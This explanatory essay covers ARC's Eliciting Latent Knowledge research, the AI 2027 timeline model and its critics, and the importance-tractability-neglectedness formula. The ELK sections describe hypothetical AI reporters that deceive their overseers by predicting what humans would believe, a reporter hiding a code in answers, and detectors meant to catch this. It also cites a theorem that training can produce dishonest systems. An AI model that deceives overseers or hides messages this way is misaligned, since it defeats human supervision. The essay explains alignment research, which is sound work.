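"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not define knowledge and considers only cases where nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew. It says it would already be major progress if the remaining counterexamples became debatable. This leaves little room for monster-barring, since a builder can't rescue a strategy by deciding afterwards that the model did not "really" know.

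In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano had explained why he works this way. It is usually easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, so he can reject bad ideas quickly using simple examples. A method that survives should also work without anyone predicting what future AI will be like. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought a failed search would probably identify some hard cases worth knowing about.

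Christiano was optimistic partly because he felt that an AI strategically deceiving its makers was an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", which good design should be able to prevent. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that such deception happens by default and that nobody knows how to prevent it. Christiano stood by his view but reworded the sentence because two readers had found it misleading, and the original wording survives only where they quoted it.

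### Three proposals and their counterexamples

Training can separate the two reporters only if it includes cases where people watching the footage would be wrong and someone else knows the truth. The first proposal is to have one person operate the vault and try to fool another, and to train on the operator's answers. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer would give the same wrong answer, unlike the direct translator, which would answer correctly.

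The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. This reporter does perfectly in training, because a person could in principle recognise any trick the operator can invent. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

The second proposal is therefore to teach people the physics, with AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may find knowledge using far fewer resources than anything resembling science would need to explain it. They want a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the AI without one. Suppose training the predictor costs $100 million and bringing people to the same level of understanding costs $1 billion. A developer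 with $110 million could teach them only part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that imitates people with this partial knowledge would pass every test they could set, but would miss attacks that depend on the rest.

The third proposal, imitative generalization, is still only an idea. It replaces the science with a direct search for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the footage best. People would then adopt the changed picture, use it to operate the vault and label the results. The counterexample is ontology mismatch, in which the best picture has no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every pixel of the footage but still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

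Christiano had also needed to revise this counterexample. In *My research methodology*, he first imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. He then noticed that this is impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it. So he instead imagined an AI that reasons roughly about some parts of the world and uses unfamiliar concepts, and the difficulty remained.

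Christiano and colleagues found no set of training cases that overcomes ontology mismatch, so they considered penalising a reporter for how it reaches its answers. A human simulator has to reproduce a chain of human reasoning, whereas a translator might just look up the answer, so a penalty on long computations could favour the translator. But if the predictor is large enough, looking up the answer takes longer than simulating a person.

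One could also penalise a reporter for answering late in the predictor's calculation. A translator can answer once the predictor has calculated that the diamond is gone, but a human simulator needs the footage, which the predictor calculates later. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe while the theft is still uncertain. A reporter penalised for answering late could therefore learn to answer from what people will believe.

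In these exchanges the builder changes the method but keeps the goal. Each counterexample exposes an assumption that the next proposal has to do without, so the process resembles lemma-incorporation. Exception-barring is mostly against the rules, because a strategy that works only in favourable worlds counts as a failure. But if every strategy looks doomed, Christiano allows himself one form of it, which is to adopt an explicit assumption about the world and discard the failure stories that violate it.

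In December 2021 he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then opened the problem to the public with a prize contest. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) offered $5,000 for an entry that survived every counterexample on a published list, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it. The entry did not have to solve the problem. An idea could earn $50,000 if it was new to ARC and promising enough, or if it took a new idea to break. If ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to deal with that one too. ARC also paid $11,000 to four people for earlier proposals and added the counterexamples that defeated those proposals to the list.

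The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The organisers sorted about 90% of the entries into families according to the counterexample that defeats them. These are some of the main ones:

| Proposal | Counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers that fit the footage | Mention |
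| Penalise reporters that contain a usable model of human beliefs | The reporter is a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can reuse its parts | Mention |
| Reward reporters whose answers help a second AI | The reporter passes the second AI a code, hidden in answers that people can't check | Prize |
| Require small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change | Prize |
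| Penalise reporters that use many parts of the predictor | It may take fewer parts to work out what people will believe than what is true | Prize |
| Alter the predictor so that one answer changes, rerun it, and check that the other answers make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and describes what a person would expect to follow from it | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may add an entirely new way of making predictions, for which simulating a human is easier than translating | Prize |

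The proposal about small changes came from Sam Marks, who won $20,000, the largest award in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. In his example, a robber raises a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond. Raising it takes a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. The last two attempts are almost identical, but a human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the world differs between attempts. If the measure is the change in the predictor's internal state, an honest translator's answers may look just as abrupt.

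The entries converged more than the organisers had expected, and most explored ideas that ARC had already considered. This may be because few approaches exist, or because the entrants had all read the same document. The organisers also judged the contest themselves, and they admitted that their standards had differed somewhat between its two halves. But because they had published a list of objections, they could not deny an entry a prize by raising a new one.

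Another group questioned the goal. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans for which, with some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would report that the diamond is in the vault whether or not it is there.

### Is one imaginable failure enough?

Rohin Shah liked the general method but asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is convincing enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar. Abram Demski, who won a prize for the proposal about altering the predictor, likewise argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that any counterexample is fair, however improbable, if the aim is to solve the problem in the worst case.

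Alex Turner thought this method could lead researchers badly astray. He argued in the comments that if they keep assuming each speculative danger is real, they end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have discarded the simple methods most likely to work. For example, developers could take a model that has learned to imitate human data, and so already has a concept of diamonds, and reward it for approaching them. Turner guessed that the first rewards might teach the model to want diamonds rather than something about the training process, and that later training would then strengthen that desire. He accepted that he might be wrong, but he wanted people to test this by experiment before designing elaborate schemes to avoid the problem.

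Demski replied that the game allows this, since a builder can answer a counterexample by arguing that it is improbable or by testing it. Turner agreed, and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about what a test on current models can establish. Demski compared drawing conclusions from such a test to guessing the landscape beyond a hill from the near side.

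Christiano and his colleagues reply that a method that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another. Christiano also doubts that a method that fails on simple kinds of reasoning will succeed on complicated ones, since he has seen no proposal that relies on a network being messy. These are good reasons for some people to work on the worst case, but they do not show that a method with a counterexample will fail in practice, and ARC never said they did. ARC wrote in its contest announcement that the situations described in counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice", and Christiano estimated a chance of around 50% that theory would produce no big insights and leave everything to experiments. Turner's objection therefore applies mainly to readers who assume that a proposal with a counterexample is useless.

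### Proofs and experiments

In 2022 ARC suspected that better training data would never be enough, and that a solution would have to look inside the model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Even if whoever evaluates the answers makes no mistakes during training, the training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. This can happen when the evaluator would make mistakes in other situations and the training doesn't favor some perfectly performing systems over others. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn their pattern, every fully capable system will be dishonest.

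Friedl and colleagues turn the counterexample to the obvious training method into a theorem. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is, and it does not cover training that favours some systems because of how they work internally. They also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. The difficulty that Christiano and colleagues could not resolve therefore remains unproven.

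Experiments have mostly tested easier versions of the problem. A visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the idea made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, whose authors include Nora Belrose, describes one such experiment, in which researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity. Probes on the middle layers usually found the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one, and the best method recovered 89% of the performance lost to the errors. So a model can represent an answer it does not give, and researchers can sometimes read it. This was easier than the full problem because the questions used human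 concepts and the researchers knew the true answers.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities match the beliefs implied by its other answers. For the best models, the answer to one direct question captured over 90% of the predictive value of a belief inferred from many responses. Weaker models did much worse. The result for the best models is encouraging about ordinary honesty, but a human simulator, which always gives the answers a person would give, could pass the same test.

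### From latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

ARC moved to the more basic question of why a network behaves as it does. Normally, the predictor predicts that a diamond will be visible because one is there. If researchers could identify that reason, they could notice when the predictor makes the same prediction for a different reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires explanations of a network's behaviour, and full proofs are infeasible for large networks, so ARC began to study heuristic arguments. These are estimates based on reasonable assumptions, such as that two quantities are unrelated. Researchers keep these assumptions until they find a reason to revise them.

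In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. (The number 12 has three, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.) Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random and 520 have an even number, so sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A heuristic estimate starts at 50%, because nothing favours even over odd, and corrects only for the numbers we checked. The sample has 20 more even cases than the expected 500, which among a billion numbers leaves the estimate at practically 50%. If the true share were different, ARC would expect there to be a reason that someone could find and add to the estimate.

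The heuristic method does not rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble those already seen. A human simulator would pass a test that relies on this assumption, because it behaves perfectly in every case that people can check.

By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had organised much of its work around the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method that works from the network's internal structure can estimate its average behaviour at least as well as sampling does. ARC has such a method for simple networks with random weights, and it often needs less computation than sampling. ARC and the company AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve ARC's methods for these networks. Entrants compete on the quality of their estimates, so nobody has to judge whether a counterexample is plausible.

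Trained networks are harder, because training gives them structure that random ones lack. Scrambling is also a problem again. In 2022, a scrambled human simulator was the counterexample that defeated proposals to search the reporter for a model of human beliefs. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled this way, so in the worst case no analysis could reveal how a finished network works. ARC now plans to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

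Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part closest to the original problem, is mostly on hold. Winer writes that he can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. The diamond problem is also unsolved, and in 2026 Anthropic still used it as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and estimated that its work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. Winer wants fully understood examples of structure in very simple programs. ARC does not yet have a non-trivial one, and Winer says that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if the approach is wrong, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

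## The AI 2027 timeline model and its critics

Forecasters can constrain themselves, much as ARC did with its list of objections, by publishing an argument as a computer program. A critic can then change one assumption, rerun the program and see how much the result changes.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at a leading AI company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. One of its two endings is a catastrophe, but the dispute described here was about the dates.

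Many readers took 2027 as the date the group expected. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been the most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every later year at most 10% considers 2027 the most likely year but thinks AI will probably arrive later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028. Eli Lifland, who led the work on timelines, had a median of 2031. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

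### How the model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This AI would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies at that speed for each of its research engineers.

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extended a trend that METR had measured in the time horizons of AIs. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take skilled people an hour. The best public model in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of human working time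 on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The program then added time for making the AI cheap and fast, subtracted a little because companies have better models than they release, and sped up progress as AI began to help with AI research. It drew most of these numbers at random from wide ranges and repeated the calculation many times.

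The second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It estimated when AI would match the best human score, then added time for harder skills such as handling large codebases and working from vague instructions. Lifland trusted this method more.

With his numbers, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second December 2028. His own median was 2030, because he expected the models to contain mistakes. Three professional forecasters who also took part had a combined median of 2033.

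### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The accelerating curve drew the most criticism. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

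The curve also makes the starting point and the target matter much less than one would expect. The table leaves out the speedup from AI research.

| Start and target | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 months | 45 months |

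Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve it takes only eight more months to reach. On the same curve, an AI that starts with tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach Jurkovic's target only about 15 months later than one that starts at 15 minutes. A Reddit user ran the full program with the 15-nanosecond starting point. The median arrival date moved later, to 2035, because the program also included the other curves, but the most likely arrival date stayed in 2026.

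Lifland answered that anyone who assumes a far weaker starting AI should also think it less likely that acceleration has begun. That is reasonable, but the original program did not include this connection. In a May 2025 update, Lifland made acceleration more likely as horizons grow. This is lemma-incorporation, since a previously unstated assumption became an explicit part of the model.

### Titotal's critique

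In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal posted a long critique on the forums. He argued that the write-up gave little reason to prefer this accelerating curve to any other. He fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's only 11 data points, and they fit about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale, without endorsing any of them. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from less than a year away to never.

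One of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments for acceleration even counted against it. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is when measured by release dates.

He also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. Its central accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. It also implied that help from AI had made AI research about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was between 3% and 30%. The "steady" curve was not steady, because the program added the same speedup from AI research to every case.

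Some of Titotal's complaints were about differences between the program and its description. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program instead used the forecasters' own guesses for when AI would match the best human score. Titotal at first called this a falsehood, then found the guesses in a table he had missed and apologised, though he still thought the presentation was misleading. A graph that members of the group had shared as their prediction did not come from the program. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, not 10%.

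### What the forecasters conceded and defended

Lifland replied in the comments for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model, withdrew the argument about release delays, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but later crossed this out and said that it might.

The most important mistake was in how the program estimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 now and a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5, the extra speed is 0.1 now and 7.5 at the end. The program was supposed to interpolate between these two values, which would make the extra speed halfway there √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, for a total factor of 1.87. It instead interpolated between the whole factors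 and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. The same mistake explains much of the model's poor match with the past. When extended backwards, the faulty formula gives factors below 1, which would mean that AI once slowed research down, while the intended formula never does.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* puts the effect of this mistake at about nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted the May changes, which moved the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of that shift came from recognising that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Together, the corrections moved the median to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

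Lifland and his colleagues kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given acceleration more than 45%. They mainly argue that an AI better than people at everything can do tasks of any length, so its time horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so they conclude that growth must accelerate at some point. Titotal had objected that an infinite horizon would mean doing tasks that take a person forever. Lifland's group replied that the AI only has to do whatever people can do, which answers his objection.

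But Lifland and Jurkovic had been less sure in April. They had written that horizons might never become infinite, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. An AI could outperform everyone and still fail at more than 20% of very long projects. Even if growth must accelerate eventually, it may not have begun to do so by 2025, and 10% may not have been the right figure.

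The AI Futures Project and titotal also disagreed about how people should use a weak model. He thought they should not base life decisions on such a poorly supported model, and should choose plans that work under great uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid assuming something about timing. Someone who chooses to spend years at law school is assuming that AI will not soon make the degree worthless, even if they never put a number on it.

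Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but defended using imperfect models. Its author had already tried the program with the chance of acceleration set to roughly zero, because the curve looked suspicious. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, and complained about the word "bad" in his title.

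A commenter argued more harshly that if the result depends heavily on numbers chosen by intuition, one might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland agreed that having so many adjustable numbers was a reason to distrust the model, but said that building it had changed his mind and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's February 2025 update is some evidence for this. Before anyone had criticised the model in public, he moved his median from 2027 to 2028 and gave the second method as his main reason.

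### The replacement model

On 31 December 2025 the group published a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With every input set to its median, the old time-horizon method had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth accelerated. The new one predicted December 2031. The group broke the five-year difference down roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
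|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder, partly because of the mistake in the program | 2 years |
| New estimates for various inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the shift in the forecast came from new measurements showing that time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted. So the forecast moved mostly because the group had improved its reasoning, and the largest change was to the part of the program where titotal had found the mistake.

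The new model still depended heavily on the accelerating curve, though. When Kokotajlo switched to steady doubling and left his other numbers alone, the forecast for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed a doubling time of about four months, as in the most recent data, the forecast was 2030.

The group answered this objection only in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement over acceleration. They added one method based on AI company revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up programmers, and gave the second the most weight.

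That method also has a simple version. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated once programmers were 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. A METR study had found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were underestimates, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4 times. Here the starting point does matter, since starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030 and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

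Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had guessed the inputs to all three. According to the update itself, the forecasters may also have been unconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

### How the medians moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
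|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

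The milestones differ, so the entries in each column aren't directly comparable. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, which also has to be extremely fast and cheap. A superhuman AI researcher replaces the human researchers as well. The group defined each milestone clearly, but a reader who sees only the dates could mistake a switch between milestones for a revised forecast.

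In January 2026, several newspapers made a different mistake. They compared 2027, which the AI Futures Project had previously given as the most likely year, with the group's new median, and so reported a longer delay than the group had announced. The group published a correction that month and accepted some of the blame for not having shown its old medians prominently.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began moving the forecast dates earlier again because METR's newer measurements showed time horizons doubling faster. By August the group judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in the original story. The story was right about coding automation in early 2026 but wrong that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of the year. AI's contribution to research was much further behind schedule than most other measures.

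### The report on Anthropic

Three months later, that help seemed to be ahead of schedule. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR found that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. Its main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, though other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of the study leaves out the evidence.

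If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the original story. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

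When the group replaced the old model, it lowered its estimate of early help from AI, and METR's figures suggest that the new estimate was too low. The old formula was still faulty, though a faulty formula can by luck come closer to the truth than a correct one with bad inputs. If AI does take over research in 2027, the story's date will have been about right, even though the program that supported it in April 2025 was wrong.

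### Did the conclusion move enough?

The forecasters made their 2025 revisions mostly in response to criticism and their 2026 revisions mostly in response to new data. In both years, their own medians moved roughly in line with their reasons. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI by two years, after corrections had moved the model's median for a superhuman coder by a little over two years. He could reasonably have moved his less, because he had already allowed for undiscovered mistakes.

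The group's broadest claim hardly changed. In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". That was true at a probability of 55% and arguably still true at 30%, so the corrections could not have refuted it, but critics can hold the group to its percentages.

The shift of November 2026 also followed a rule Kokotajlo had written down beforehand. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he said he expected benchmark progress to slow within a year or two and would shorten his timelines if it kept pace or sped up. Progress then sped up, at least at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also said openly that their model had been wrong and that they could not yet firmly explain why, which is the kind of admission Lakatos asked for.

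Still, one report on one company, with important evidence removed, is weak support for so large a change. If the true acceleration were 1.1 instead of 1.9, AI would be adding only about 8% to the speed of progress. One of the new forecasts, a median of February 2027, comes from only those runs of Lifland and colleagues' model that matched METR's estimate. Few runs matched it, which is evidence that the model is faulty and therefore a reason to trust those runs less.

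They also used simple methods alongside this forecast. Extending recent trends in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and the slowest of the other simple methods gave mid-2028. These methods leave out any further acceleration and are easier to check. If human researchers are still doing essential work at the leading AI companies in late 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, all of these forecasts will have been too early.

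## The importance, tractability and neglectedness formula

A donor who accepts one of these AI forecasts still has to decide whether the next million dollars should go to AI safety, malaria or factory farming. Effective altruists usually start by asking how much good it would do to solve each problem (importance, or scale), how much progress extra resources would bring (tractability, or solvability), and how few resources it already receives (neglectedness). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours publishes a version with numerical answers that can be multiplied together.

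### Three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the value of an extra dollar into three parts:

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | Proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars |

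Multiplying the three cancels the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources, which leaves good done ÷ extra dollars.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so one can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on ending factory farming. That ratio of at least 3,000 puts factory farming about seven points ahead on neglectedness.

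### From a list of good signs to a product

The factors began as a list from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that thought most philanthropists chose their causes based on personal feeling. It had started a project called GiveWell Labs to search beyond charities with proven results. In May 2012, GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection* named four signs of a good cause: a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, a shortage of people able to close the gap through business or politics, a shortage of other strong philanthropists, and good results from the philanthropists already working on the cause. The last sign, which the later formula omits, can favour a crowded cause, because if funders keep finding excellent projects there, others may still be unfunded.

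GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky soon shortened the list to potential impact and underinvestment by other philanthropists. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) reported that two of 82 foundations worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other global catastrophic risk except climate change. A year later, GiveWell (2013) was looking for causes with unusually little philanthropic funding for their importance and tractability.

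By May 2014 there were three named criteria, which Karnofsky called importance, tractability and crowdedness in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*. He warned that GiveWell could judge them only roughly and noted that they overlap. For example, it is easier to make progress on a cause with obvious gaps in existing efforts, so one can't judge tractability without considering crowdedness. He looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and did reasonably well on the others, and did not suggest multiplying the criteria together. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project that year and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

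The formula came from a series of posts Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how much to spend on a research problem when nobody knows how hard it is. Suppose solving it is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Then, if z dollars have already been spent, one more dollar raises the chance of a solution by about k/z, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z.

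Cotton-Barratt noticed that B corresponds to importance, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce GiveWell's criteria, and he took the match as some evidence that they were sound. The evidence is modest because the 1/z term follows from his assumptions about difficulty.

His derivation also suggests that tractability matters less than the other two factors. He estimated that nuclear fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, and that it has a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown 100-fold. His formula divides by the natural logarithm of 100, which is 4.6, so each extra dollar brings (1,000 ÷ 5) × (0.5 ÷ 4.6), or about $22. If a 50% chance of success instead required 10,000-fold growth, the logarithm would only double, and each extra dollar would still bring about $11. He made exceptions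 for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and for those far out of reach, such as sending people to other stars.

### Why each doubling might do the same good

Cotton-Barratt then extended the argument from one problem to a whole field. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. The first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group brings the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before, so each doubling of total spending brings roughly the same benefit, which economists call logarithmic returns.

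The argument works only if the difficulties of problems span several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to their benefits. Cotton-Barratt warned that it can fail near the beginning or end of a field. In one of his models, doubling resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 should have halved the value of the next unit. The value fell by a factor of only 1.4, because researchers had by then solved 81 of the 100 problems and were concentrating on the few that remained.

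### A problem on which nobody has spent anything

The formula fails most visibly at the beginning of a field. Suppose each doubling of spending solves another 5% of a problem. If the world already spends $10 million on it, an extra $1 million is a 10% increase. Spending doubles after about 7.3 such increases, compounded, so one increase solves about 0.69% (5 ÷ 7.3) of the problem. In general, the extra $1 million solves 5 × log₂(new spending ÷ old spending) percent of the problem.

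| Existing spending | Points solved by an extra $1 million | The same after adding $5 million to existing spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| $10 million | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| $1 million | 5 | 1.1 |
| $100,000 | 17 | 1.3 |
| 1 cent | 133 | 1.3 |
| Nothing | No limit | 1.3 |

If existing spending is as low as one cent, the formula implies that the extra million would solve more than the whole problem, and if there is no existing spending, the result is infinite.

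On the EA Forum, a commenter turned this into an objection about how people define problems. Suppose helping any poor person is equally cost-effective, and one of them, P, gets no aid. If "helping P" counts as a cause, it is completely neglected and gets an infinite score, even though helping P does no more good than helping any of the others. The reply was that this is an edge case, and that economists find price elasticities useful even though those are also infinite in some cases. That is a fair defence of using the formula for malaria and diabetes, but effective altruists use it to look for problems that almost nobody works on, so they are likely to encounter cases close to this one.

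80,000 Hours handles this difficulty by assuming that any problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract someone's attention. Another fix is to add a constant to existing spending. If the constant is $5 million, the first $1 million solves about 1.3 points, and the answer for a problem that already gets $100 million hardly changes.

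The constant makes sense if it stands for work that helps with the problem under another name. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which few people work on directly but much biomedical research helps address. The original formula relied on a hidden assumption that the spending figure includes everything relevant. Estimating the missing work would make that assumption explicit, which would be lemma-incorporation. Choosing $5 million only because the results look sensible is closer to exception-barring. The value chosen matters a great deal for new problems, since the first $1 million solves 5 points if the constant is $1 million and 0.14 if it is $50 million.

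Using the same constant everywhere also makes the result depend on how a problem is divided. Suppose the world spends $1 billion on a problem, split equally among a thousand parts. Under the original formula, a dollar does the same good whether one assesses the whole or a part, because importance and spending both shrink a thousandfold. If $5 million is added to spending in both cases, a dollar seems to do only about a sixth as much good when one assesses a part as when one assesses the whole. The constant therefore has to shrink with the problem, as an estimate of related work would.

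### Objections that led to caveats

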